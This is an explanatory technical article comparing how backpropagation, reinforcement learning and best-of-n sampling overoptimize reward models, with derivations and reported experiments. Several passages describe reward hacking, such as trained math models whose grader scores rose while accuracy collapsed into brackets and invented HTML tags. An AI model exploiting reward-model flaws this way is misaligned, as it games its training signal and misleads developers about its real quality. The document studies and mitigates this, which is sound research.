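# How fast gradient-based and sampling-based optimizers overoptimize the same reward model

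## Reward models, three ways to optimize against them, and how overoptimization is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output of a generative model, such as an answer to a question or a picture made from a caption, and returns a number estimating how much people would like it. Developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, and fine-tuning a chatbot or an image generator requires far more judgments than people can supply. Developers can then adjust the generator automatically so that its outputs score higher. But the score is only an estimate, and if the adjustment goes on long enough, the score often keeps rising while the outputs stop improving and then get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. How soon it happens may depend on how the generator is adjusted.

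### What a reward model learns

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. They then took a language model, gave it an extra output that produces a single number r, and trained it to minimize

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ) ]

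where x is the post, y₊ is the summary the labeler preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the model gives the preferred summary a 50% chance of winning; a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and training on it, as *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) explains, widens the margin between preferred and rejected outputs. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

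Such a model can judge about as well as a person. A version with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, although it was trained on comparisons from Reddit, and labelers agreed with one another on 66.9%. It was also biased toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues expect errors like this because the network has limited capacity and is trained on few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. The labels are also noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. Errors of this size do little harm when the model ranks ordinary outputs, but an optimizer selects for high scores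 and therefore also for outputs whose scores are too high.

Detecting the harm from overoptimization requires a second score. The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, which the optimizer is raising. A *held-out reward* is any measure of quality that the optimizer does not train on, such as human ratings or another scorer. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. Optimizing against one model stopped producing gains on the other after about 150,000 training samples.

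A *gold reward* is a held-out reward that researchers define as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Because the large model produced the labels, its scores are correct by definition, and researchers can query it as often as they like. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup doesn't capture the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

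### How diffusion models generate, and how the optimizers differ

Most experiments that use the reward model's gradient work on diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. Sampling starts from pure static, x_T, and the network applies a series of denoising steps, often 50 or so. In most popular samplers each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, c, t) + σ_t ε

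Here c is the caption, μ_θ is the network's prediction of where the slightly cleaner image should lie, σ_t is the amount of noise set for that step, and ε is a fresh random draw. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats this chain as a sequence of decisions. The state at each step is the caption, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next image. The reward arrives once, after the last step produces the finished image. The probability of each step has a simple formula, although nobody can compute the probability of the finished image exactly. For any given set of noise draws, the finished image is also a smooth function of the network's parameters θ, so one can differentiate it with respect to θ.

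Direct reward backpropagation relies on that derivative. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, generate an image, score it, compute how the score would change with each part of the image, and carry that information back through the denoising steps to the network's weights. This gradient is called a *pathwise gradient*. The method needs a differentiable reward model whose internals the developer can access. It also needs a lot of memory, because the computation runs backward through many calls to a large network. Most implementations send the gradient through only the end of the denoising chain. *ImageReFL* (2025) describes a common version that stops at a random point within the last ten of 40 steps and sends the gradient through that one step. Clark and colleagues found that gradients through the full chain could explode,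 and that using only the last step gave the best reward for the computation spent. Some rewards, such as the output of a physical simulation, have no usable gradient. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, point out that a developer must then train a differentiable substitute, which is a learned proxy, even when accurate reward values are available.

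Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the reward's values but never differentiates the reward, so the scorer can be a black box. Black and colleagues, for example, used the size of an image file after JPEG compression as one of their rewards. The generator produces a batch of samples, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the choices behind high-scoring samples more likely. The update weights the gradient of each sample's log-probability by the sample's reward, and the result is called a *score-function gradient*. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train their summarizer, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

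Best-of-n draws n samples from the *reference model*, the generator before any optimization, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It does not change the generator, so it must draw n samples again for each use, whereas a fine-tuned model is optimized once. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are both *sampling-based optimizers* because they use only reward values. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of best-of-n. It can return only what the reference model would produce by itself, so it will not find good answers if they are very rare in that model. A large pool of candidates also makes it more likely that the winner has a high score and low quality.

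Ordinary text generation does not pass gradients from the reward model to the generator. A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities. A tiny change in the weights shifts these probabilities slightly, but the chosen token either stays the same or switches to a different one, so it provides no useful gradient. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) gives this as the reason earlier text generators, which trained against a learned critic, turned to reinforcement learning.

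Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, describe how the main workarounds go wrong. One feeds the reward model a blend of all the candidate tokens, weighted by probability. The blend is smooth, but it resembles nothing in the reward model's training data. Another scores the token actually drawn but computes the gradient as if the input had been the blend, so the gradient belongs to a different point from the one scored. Both errors grow as the generator becomes less certain of the next token. Tejaswi and colleagues mix the two inputs in proportion to that uncertainty. Lin and Zhang use the gradient more sparingly, to choose single tokens to insert where the model is unsure. They then let the model continue and keep the best-scoring continuation.

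Most experiments with pathwise gradients are on image generation, while the controlled gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n on text, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the optimizer or from the kind of generator.

### The turning point

A graph of overoptimization plots proxy reward and held-out reward against the amount of optimization. Both curves start at zero and at first rise together, because improving the outputs is the easiest way to raise proxy reward. Then the held-out curve flattens, peaks and falls, while the proxy curve keeps rising. The peak of the held-out curve is the *turning point*. Overoptimization is the further gain in proxy reward after this point, while held-out reward is flat or falling.

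Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments as the held-out measure. They optimized summarizers to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. An overoptimized model scores higher on new prompts too, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. The symptoms Lambert mentions include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model favors them.

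Saying that one optimizer overoptimizes "faster" than another could refer to how fast the proxy reward rises, how soon the held-out reward peaks, or how high that peak is, and an answer to one does not settle the others. Clark and colleagues raised the score of a widely used aesthetic classifier more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method had, which is a result about the proxy. If backpropagation took the generator through the same series of intermediate models as reinforcement learning, only 200 times faster, the held-out reward would peak 200 times sooner but at the same proxy reward and the same height. A developer who stopped at the peak would get an equally good model. The peak's height, or the proxy reward at which it occurs, would change only if the gradient led the generator along a different route, for example toward images that the scorer badly misjudges.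 Clark and colleagues did see their images improve at first and later collapse into near-copies of one high-scoring picture, so a turning point exists for their method. Comparing it with another optimizer's turning point requires choosing a measure of progress, such as time or proxy reward.

### Measuring distance from the reference model

One candidate is distance from the starting point, which researchers measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized generator π and a reference model π_ref it is

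KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ], with outputs y drawn from π.

For each output sampled from the optimized generator, we calculate how many times more likely it is than it was under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 1 nat means that outputs have become about 2.7 times more likely on (geometric) average.

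For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

We can rank every output the reference model might produce by proxy reward and describe each by its quantile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by this factor. Averaged over the best of n draws, the logarithm of the factor is log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, the average equals log n − (n−1)/n.

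With n = 16 the formula gives about 1.8 nats, and with n = 1,000 about 5.9. It grows slowly after that, reaching about 8.4 at the n = 12,500 used by Coste and colleagues and about 10 at the 60,000 used by Gao and colleagues. Many papers have treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most return the good one every time, a divergence of log 2 or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Long answers and images seldom repeat, so the error should be small for them, and larger for short answers from a model that produces few distinct outputs.

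Fine-tuned models have no such formula. For a language model, researchers estimate the divergence from samples. For a diffusion model, they cannot compute the probability of a finished image, so they add up the divergences of the individual denoising steps. Uehara and colleagues give each step's contribution as ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / 2σ_t², the squared distance between the fine-tuned and reference models' predictions divided by twice the noise variance at that step. The expected total, called the *path KL*, is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of finished images. Researchers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to keep the generator close to the reference model, as Stiennon and colleagues did. They can also fix a *divergence budget* in advance and compare what each optimizer achieves within it.

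### What goes on the horizontal axis

Divergence is one of at least five quantities that could stand for the "amount of optimization":

- **Updates to the generator.** This is what a training log records, but the size of an update depends on the learning rate and the batch.
- **Reward evaluations**, the number of outputs the reward model has scored. Clark and colleagues plot their comparison with reinforcement learning this way.
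- **GPU time**, which also covers the cost of generating samples and of running gradients backward. For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
- **Proxy reward** itself. Comparing the held-out reward of two optimizers at the same proxy reward is a *matched-proxy comparison*.
- **KL divergence** from the reference model, the most common choice for language models, although Gao and colleagues doubt that it can compare different optimizers.

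The choice of measure can change which optimizer appears to overoptimize faster. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers for two fine-tuning runs against the same reward model, one using backpropagation with 16 images per update and the other using reinforcement learning with 256. It shows how far each run has gone when its held-out reward peaks.

| Position at the turning point | Backpropagation | Reinforcement learning | Peaks sooner |
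|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 400 | 300 | Reinforcement learning |
| Reward evaluations | 6,400 | 76,800 | Backpropagation |
| GPU time | 4 hours | 16 hours | Backpropagation |
| Gain in proxy reward | 2.4 points | 2.0 points | Reinforcement learning |
| KL divergence | 30 nats | 45 nats | Backpropagation |

In the same two runs, backpropagation would overoptimize four times as fast when measured by GPU compute but last longer when measured by proxy reward, since its score can rise by 2.4 points before quality drops. The second measure helps in deciding how far to trust the proxy. No row shows which of the two peaks is higher. Best-of-n would have no entry in the row for updates because it makes none.

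## What theory predicts about gradients and samples

Backpropagation and reinforcement learning update the simplest kind of generator in the same direction on average, so any difference in how they overoptimize has to come from noise in their gradient estimates or from how people implement them.

### Two estimates of the same gradient

Take a generator that outputs d numbers, each equal to a trainable mean plus random noise:

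x = μ + σε

Here μ is the list of means, ε is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the width of the noise. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing outputs, and one that outputs μ + σε is called a Gaussian policy. Training should change μ to raise the expected reward, J(μ) = E[r(μ + σε)].

To get the pathwise gradient, we hold the noise fixed and move μ. The output moves by the same amount, so the reward changes at a rate equal to its own slope:

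∇J = E[ ∇r(x) ]

To get the score-function gradient, we hold the output fixed and ask how much more likely it becomes as μ moves. The logarithm of the density of x is −‖x − μ‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to μ is (x − μ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Weighting this by the reward gives

∇J = E[ r(x) ε/σ ]

This second formula moves μ toward the noise draws that earned high rewards. The two are equal because the bell curve φ has the derivative φ′(ε) = −εφ(ε). In one dimension,

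E[ r(μ + σε) ε ] = −∫ r(μ + σε) φ′(ε) dε = σ ∫ r′(μ + σε) φ(ε) dε = σ E[ r′(x) ]

The middle step is integration by parts, and dividing both ends by σ gives the two formulas. This result, Stein's identity, holds for any differentiable reward that grows more slowly than the tails of the bell curve shrink. The same argument works for each coordinate in d dimensions.

The result carries over to diffusion models because a noisy denoising chain is a series of Gaussian steps. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) makes this point when explaining the choice of reinforcement learning to train an image generator that needs fewer steps. Both estimators have the same expected gradient over the same noisy chain, so with very large batches and very small updates, the two methods would take a generator through the same intermediate models and reach the same turning point.

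### Why the score-function estimate needs more samples

Real batches are small, and at that size the estimators differ a great deal. If the reward is linear, r(x) = g·x, its gradient is g everywhere, so the pathwise estimate is exactly g for every sample and has zero variance.

For the score-function estimate, we first subtract the mean reward g·μ. This leaves the expectation unchanged, because ε averages to zero, and it removes some of the noise. What remains of the reward is σ(g·ε), so one sample gives the estimate (g·ε)ε. Its average is g. Its average squared length is ‖g‖²(d + 2), because the coordinate of ε along g contributes E[ε₁⁴] = 3 and each of the other d − 1 coordinates contributes 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves

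total variance = ‖g‖²(d + 1)

Without the subtraction, the variance would be larger by (g·μ)²d/σ².

Averaging over N samples divides the variance by N, so the random error exceeds the gradient until N reaches about d. Stable Diffusion, the image generator in many of these experiments, denoises a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, so d is 16,384. With 256 samples, the averaged estimate would be about eight times as long as the true gradient and point about 83 degrees away from it.

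The errors cancel over many updates, but they also move the generator away from the reference model without raising the reward. After T updates of equal size, the squared distance due to error is (d + 1)/(NT) times the squared distance due to the true gradient. In the same example, the two squared distances are equal after 64 updates, and the one due to error is a tenth of the other after 640. For a Gaussian policy, the KL divergence is proportional to squared distance, so a short reinforcement-learning run could diverge further from the reference model than backpropagation does for the same gain in proxy reward, even with identical expected gradients.

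This calculation trains μ directly. A real network shares its weights across all images and captions, so the effective number of dimensions may be much smaller than the number of pixels. However, Tighkhorshid and colleagues note that the variance grows with the number of denoising steps, of which there are many, because the final reward multiplies the sum of the noise terms from every step.

### The gradient-based algorithms, step by step

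Nobody computes the ideal pathwise gradient of a large image model. The earliest of the algorithms here, reward feedback learning (ReFL), came with *ImageReward* (2023), which trained a general-purpose reward model for images on 137,000 expert comparisons. One update, as Clark and colleagues write it out, goes like this:

1. Draw a caption and a starting image x_T of pure noise.
2. Pick a random step t near the end of the chain, and denoise down to it without keeping anything for the backward pass. Clark and colleagues choose among the last 20 of 50 steps.
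3. Jump from there to a predicted clean image, x̂₀ = (x_t − b_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / a_t. The network's output ε_θ is its guess at the noise in x_t, and a_t and b_t are the proportions of image and noise at that step.
4. Score x̂₀, differentiate the score through that one call to the network, and update the weights.

The jump saves memory, but the reward model has to judge a prediction that may still be blurry. Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), the method of Clark and colleagues, always finishes the image first. At each of 50 steps it predicts x̂₀ as above and then mixes back a smaller amount of the same predicted noise:

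x_{t−1} = a_{t−1} x̂₀ + b_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

This sampler, DDIM, draws no new noise after the start, so given the caption and x_T, the finished image depends only on the weights. DRaFT differentiates the image's reward through all 50 network calls, while DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV, for "low variance", starts from DRaFT-1. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it with one network call, and adds the gradient of the new image's reward to the total. Doing this twice per image requires about 10% more computation.

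Truncating the backward pass also changes the direction of the gradient. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient from the last step alone was nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the last K steps when K was above 30. We can therefore infer little about DRaFT-1 or ReFL from the equality of expectations, because they follow a different gradient from the one that reinforcement learning estimates. The full gradient may not be the better guide in practice, since it tends to explode. Limiting its norm helped DRaFT-50, but DRaFT-50 still performed worse than the truncated versions.

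Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, saw another failure with the full chain. Within two epochs, their model produced the same image whatever the caption. Their method, AlignProp, also uses DDIM but differentiates through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, for each update. A fixed K would favor late steps, which mostly set fine detail, over early steps, which set the content of the picture.

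AlignProp also shows how full backpropagation fits on one GPU. Storing everything for 50 steps would take about a terabyte of memory. Training small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the original weights cuts the number of trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory to about 500 gigabytes. Storing only part of each computation and recomputing the rest during the backward pass cuts the memory further, to 15 gigabytes.

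Prabhudesai and colleagues interpret the collapse as overoptimization, whereas in Clark and colleagues' experiments, backpropagating through the full chain raised the reward less. Exploding gradients could cause either result, so neither shows that an accurate pathwise gradient overoptimizes sooner.

### The policy-gradient algorithm

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), from Black and colleagues, uses the score-function gradient. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives it as

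∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

where p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) is the density of one denoising step. For a Gaussian step, ∇ log p_θ is the noise drawn at that step, divided by σ_t and carried back to the weights through the predicted mean, as in the one-step example. The formula as it stands allows one update per batch, because the samples must come from the current weights. To reuse a batch, Black and colleagues correct for the change in weights and clip the correction, as PPO does. The procedure is then:

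1. Generate a batch of images with a sampler that adds noise at each step. Store every intermediate image and the log-density of every step.
2. Score the finished images. Subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation, which gives each image an advantage A.
3. For every step of every image, compute the ratio ρ_t of the step's density under the current weights to its density under the weights that generated it.
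4. Update the weights to raise the average of min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) A ), where κ is a small number.
5. After a few such updates, discard the batch and generate a new one.

The clipping in the fourth step removes the incentive to change the model too much using old data. If an image scored above average, raising the density of one of its denoising steps improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1 + κ, after which that step's gradient is zero. As Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out, this limits each round of updates but not how far the model moves over many rounds. DDPO also needs a sampler that adds noise, because the densities in the ratio would not exist otherwise.

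| Algorithm | What the reward model scores | What the reward's gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | A clean image predicted from a random late step | One network call |
| DRaFT | The finished image | All 50 steps |
| DRaFT-K | The finished image | The last K steps |
| DRaFT-LV | The finished image and re-noised copies of it | The last step, once for each copy |
| AlignProp | The finished image | A random number of final steps, 0 to 50 |
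| DDPO | The finished image | Nothing; only the reward's value enters |

The two families can overlap. Clark and colleagues also tried deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method. It trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image, then differentiates that network. The method beat full DRaFT but not the truncated versions.

### A reward model with ripples

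A common intuition is that a gradient finds small flaws in a reward model that random sampling would step over. A one-dimensional example shows when this is true. Let the true reward be x, and let the proxy reward have a ripple on top:

r(x) = x + A sin(wx), with A = 0.1 and w = 20

The ripple changes the proxy by at most 0.1, but its slope, Aw cos(wx), varies between −2 and 2. The total slope therefore ranges from −1 to 3, and the proxy has a small peak every 0.31 units.

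Suppose a generator without noise starts at x = 0.15, where the proxy's slope is about −0.98. Gradient ascent lowers x to the nearest peak, at 0.105, and stops. The proxy rises from 0.164 to 0.191 while the true reward falls from 0.15 to 0.105, which is overoptimization on a tiny scale.

Now add Gaussian noise of width σ = 0.1 to the output. The expected proxy reward is

J(μ) = μ + A e^{−w²σ²/2} sin(wμ)

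With these numbers the exponential is e^{−2}, or 0.135. The ripple's maximum slope falls from 2 to 0.27, so the total slope stays between 0.73 and 1.27, and the generator moves up from μ = 0.15 without getting stuck. Both estimators have this same expected gradient, by Stein's identity. The smoothing comes from the policy's noise, so backpropagation through a noisy generator is smoothed too, and reinforcement learning with too little noise is not. In this example, the generator can get stuck again when σ falls below about 0.06.

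DRaFT and AlignProp lose this protection when they use a sampler that adds no noise after the start. Each starting image then leads to exactly one finished image, and the gradient is the slope of the reward at that image. Some averaging remains because all starting images share the same weights, but a flexible network could still move each image to its own nearest peak in the reward. Clark and colleagues got similar results with a sampler that adds noise at every step, which suggests that the choice of sampler has little effect on how well training works. Their result is weaker evidence about overoptimization, and the last steps, where their best versions compute the gradient, add little noise anyway.

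Noise does not remove broad errors. If the proxy's error varies over distances much longer than σ, the exponential is close to 1 and both estimators follow the error. A reward model's preference for long summaries is probably a broad error.

The protection also lasts only while the noise stays wide. If training can change σ as well as μ, near a peak of the ripple it can raise J by shrinking σ, which brings the ripple back. Diffusion samplers usually fix σ_t in advance, but a language model has no fixed noise, and reinforcement learning can make its choice of tokens less and less random.

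Ripples can even give the pathwise estimate the higher variance. At w = 20, a single pathwise sample has a variance of about 2 and a single score-function sample about 2.5, once we subtract the mean reward. At w = 200, with the ripple no taller, the pathwise variance rises to 200 and the score-function variance stays at 2.5. So the pathwise estimate is precise only if the reward model is smooth on the scale of the policy's noise. The score-function variance still grows with the dimension d, so in high dimensions, which estimate has the lower variance depends on the reward model.

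### How far best-of-n can go

The number of samples limits how high a reward best-of-n can reach. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. That average rises to 3.2 for 1,000 samples and about 4.3 for 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used. A single sample is more than 10 standard deviations above the mean with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so we would need about 10²³ samples to expect even one, which is more than any computer could generate or score.

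Gradient ascent on a linear reward can shift the mean by ten standard deviations in a hundred updates of a tenth of a standard deviation each, and the last update is no harder than the first. Reinforcement learning can do the same using only reward values, because it draws each new batch from the generator that earlier updates have already shifted. The obstacle to reaching a shift this large is therefore drawing every sample from a fixed reference model.

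Best-of-n could in principle move as far from the reference model as the shifted distribution, but it would take too many samples. The shifted distribution is 50 nats from the reference model, and the best of 10²³ samples would be about 52 nats away. Since nobody can draw that many, a best-of-n experiment may end before it reaches a turning point that fine-tuning would pass. This may be why a graph shows no fall in held-out reward for best-of-n.

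The number of samples needed also depends heavily on the shape of the reward distribution. If the upper tail falls off as in an exponential distribution, about 60,000 samples are enough for a gain of 10 standard deviations. High rewards this common in the reference model's outputs may well be errors of the reward model, and best-of-n would find them.

### Reward score matching

A diffusion model has dozens of steps rather than the Gaussian example's one, and the quality of each estimate changes from step to step. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *Reward Score Matching* by writing both families of methods as attempts to learn the same target. The "score" in the title is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images with respect to the image. The sampler uses it to move a noisy image in a direction that makes it more probable, and a diffusion model is in effect a network that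 estimates this gradient.

Suppose we want high expected reward minus α times the path KL. Let V_t(x_t) be the value of a noisy image, roughly the final reward to expect if denoising continues from it. The best fine-tuned model then has the score

s*(x_t) = s_ref(x_t) + (1/α) ∇V_t(x_t)

where s_ref is the score of the reference model. Fine-tuning amounts to teaching the network this corrected score. Nobody can compute ∇V_t exactly, because it averages over all the ways in which denoising could continue, so every method replaces it with an estimate. ReFL, DRaFT and other gradient-based methods use *first-order* estimates, which contain the slope of the reward. DDPO and its relatives use *zeroth-order* estimates, which multiply the final reward by the noise drawn at the step. Lee and colleagues use Stein's identity to prove that the zeroth-order estimate, with denoising carried through to the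 end, has the correct expectation.

The equivalence is close but not exact. Most implementations estimate the gradient of the expected final reward and add a KL penalty separately at each step. This omits the effect of early steps on later KL penalties, so the result differs from the gradient of the full objective. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the difference but leave open when it matters.

First-order estimates are biased mainly at the noisy end of the chain. To avoid differentiating through all the remaining steps, methods such as ReFL score a clean image predicted from x_t. That prediction is an average of all the images x_t could still become. If half of them show a dog on the left and half show it on the right, the average is a blur with two faint dogs, and the reward model's score for it differs from the average score of the possible images. The gradient at the blurred image can also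 be wrong, and taking more samples does not correct it. Some methods train a small extra network to correct the bias, but Lee and colleagues found that its output was negligible. The bias is small near the clean end, where few possible images remain.

Zeroth-order estimates have the opposite problem. Late steps add little noise, so the noise sampled at any one of them hardly affects the reward. Most of the variation in reward comes from other steps, and the estimate divides that variation by a small σ_t. The estimate is still correct on average, but its variance is large, and reducing it requires sampling many continuations from the same noisy image.

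Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem where they could calculate the right answer. Given equal computation, a first-order estimate that covered only the next step was severely biased at noisy steps, while a zeroth-order estimate that ran to the end needed many more samples. Subtracting the mean reward reduced the error without extra computation. With few samples, a biased estimate that covered only the next few steps could be more accurate than the unbiased one.

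These errors suggest that the two families may find different flaws in a reward model first. Many first-order methods give little weight to the noisy steps, which mostly determine what a picture contains and where, while improved zeroth-order methods give little weight to the clean steps, which determine texture and detail. Backpropagation might therefore exploit a scorer's bias toward certain textures and styles, and reinforcement learning might exploit its errors about content. When Lee and colleagues used existing first-order methods to train on captions that require specific content, performance dropped sharply. They improved it by taking the reward's gradient at the finished image and giving the noisy steps more weight.

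The division is not clean, however, because all steps share one set of weights. Clark and colleagues applied their trained matrices during only part of the chain and found that DRaFT-1, which is trained through only the last step, had changed the model's behavior throughout the chain. The framework also describes how well each method increases the proxy reward, but has no term for the gap between the proxy and the true reward. Lee and colleagues say that their redesigned methods do not eliminate reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward model's errors.

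### Are exploits sharp?

The ripple example implies a disadvantage for backpropagation through a noiseless sampler only if a reward model's exploitable errors are narrow. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these errors are often narrow. If the true reward changes slowly, two similar outputs cannot differ much in quality, so a proxy that gives them very different scores must be wrong about at least one. In the ripple example, the proxy's slope reaches 3 while the true slope is always 1.

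They turn this into a bound. Let the true reward change by at most L per unit of distance, and let P be the probability that two sampled outputs lie within a distance δ of each other and yet differ by more than K in proxy reward, with K larger than Lδ. Then the proxy's loss on comparisons between sampled outputs exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2 ( logistic(K) − logistic(Lδ) )² P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the bound is about 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. It shows that sharpness implies some error, but not that sharpness accounts for most errors. A second result, which assumes a Gaussian policy and a smooth proxy, is that sharp pairs are unlikely if the expected reward stays nearly constant when the weights change a little.

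In practice, Ackermann and colleagues steer training toward flat regions by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient, ‖∇J‖², from the objective. To apply this penalty, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, compute the gradient again and use the difference. In their mathematics runs, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

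They first checked whether sharpness and error are correlated. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. They periodically reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the current model instead of the original one. After each reset, the gradient jumped and then shrank as training continued. The sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's error on the model's own summaries fell with it. Judged by the gold reward, the final model beat the reference summaries in 78.1% of comparisons, while a model trained with an ordinary KL penalty beat them in 62.2%. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not close the gap. However, resets made no difference in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family (82.0% against 82.5%).

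The direct tests of the gradient penalty used Qwen 2.5 language models. In the first, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final answers, so it served as a gold reward. In the second, the models solved school math problems, and a small language model graded their solutions during training. The held-out measure was whether the final answers were correct.

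| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion (win rate) | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is the clearest case of overoptimization. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and almost none after training without a penalty. In the smaller model, Ackermann and colleagues saw the grader's scores climb while accuracy peaked early and fell, and the answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew when the cheating began. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving.

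This is good evidence that some exploits are sharp and that avoiding sharp regions helps, but it does not show that most exploits are sharp. Ackermann and colleagues note that their method could even favor a broad, flat error. An experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that such errors exist in image scorers. They used backpropagation to train a generator to make pictures of mice and other animals that a classifier would label as cats. The pictures kept the animals' shapes but took on cat-like textures, which is a visible and fairly general change, unlike a tiny perturbation of the pixels.

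The study also provides little direct evidence about pathwise gradients, because it tested the gradient penalty only with policy gradients on language models, where outputs are discrete and "distance" between two answers has no obvious definition. The penalty acts on the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the generator's weights, after the policy's randomness has smoothed the reward. DRaFT uses the slope of the reward model with respect to a single image, which can be steep even where the smoothed gradient is small. Sharp exploits still hurt reinforcement learning in these runs, so sampling from a language model evidently does not add enough noise to keep the optimizer from finding them. Backpropagation through a noiseless sampler could be even more vulnerable, but testing that would require training the same image generator with and without sampler noise and comparing held-out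 reward at equal proxy reward.

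## Language-model experiments with a known gold reward

Whether reinforcement learning or best-of-n overoptimizes faster depends on how we measure optimization. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward began to fall at a much lower KL divergence with best-of-n, but the two methods looked similar when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Later gold-reward experiments on language models mostly follow Gao and colleagues' design, and those that run both methods don't include pathwise optimizers.

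### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on human-written answers to instructions, then used it to generate pairs of answers. The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. After the runs, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference model's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

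They then optimized against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n. Only one set of PPO experiments used a KL penalty. For best-of-n, they generated a large pool of answers to each prompt and averaged over all the ways of choosing n answers from it, which gives a less noisy curve than drawing new answers for every n.

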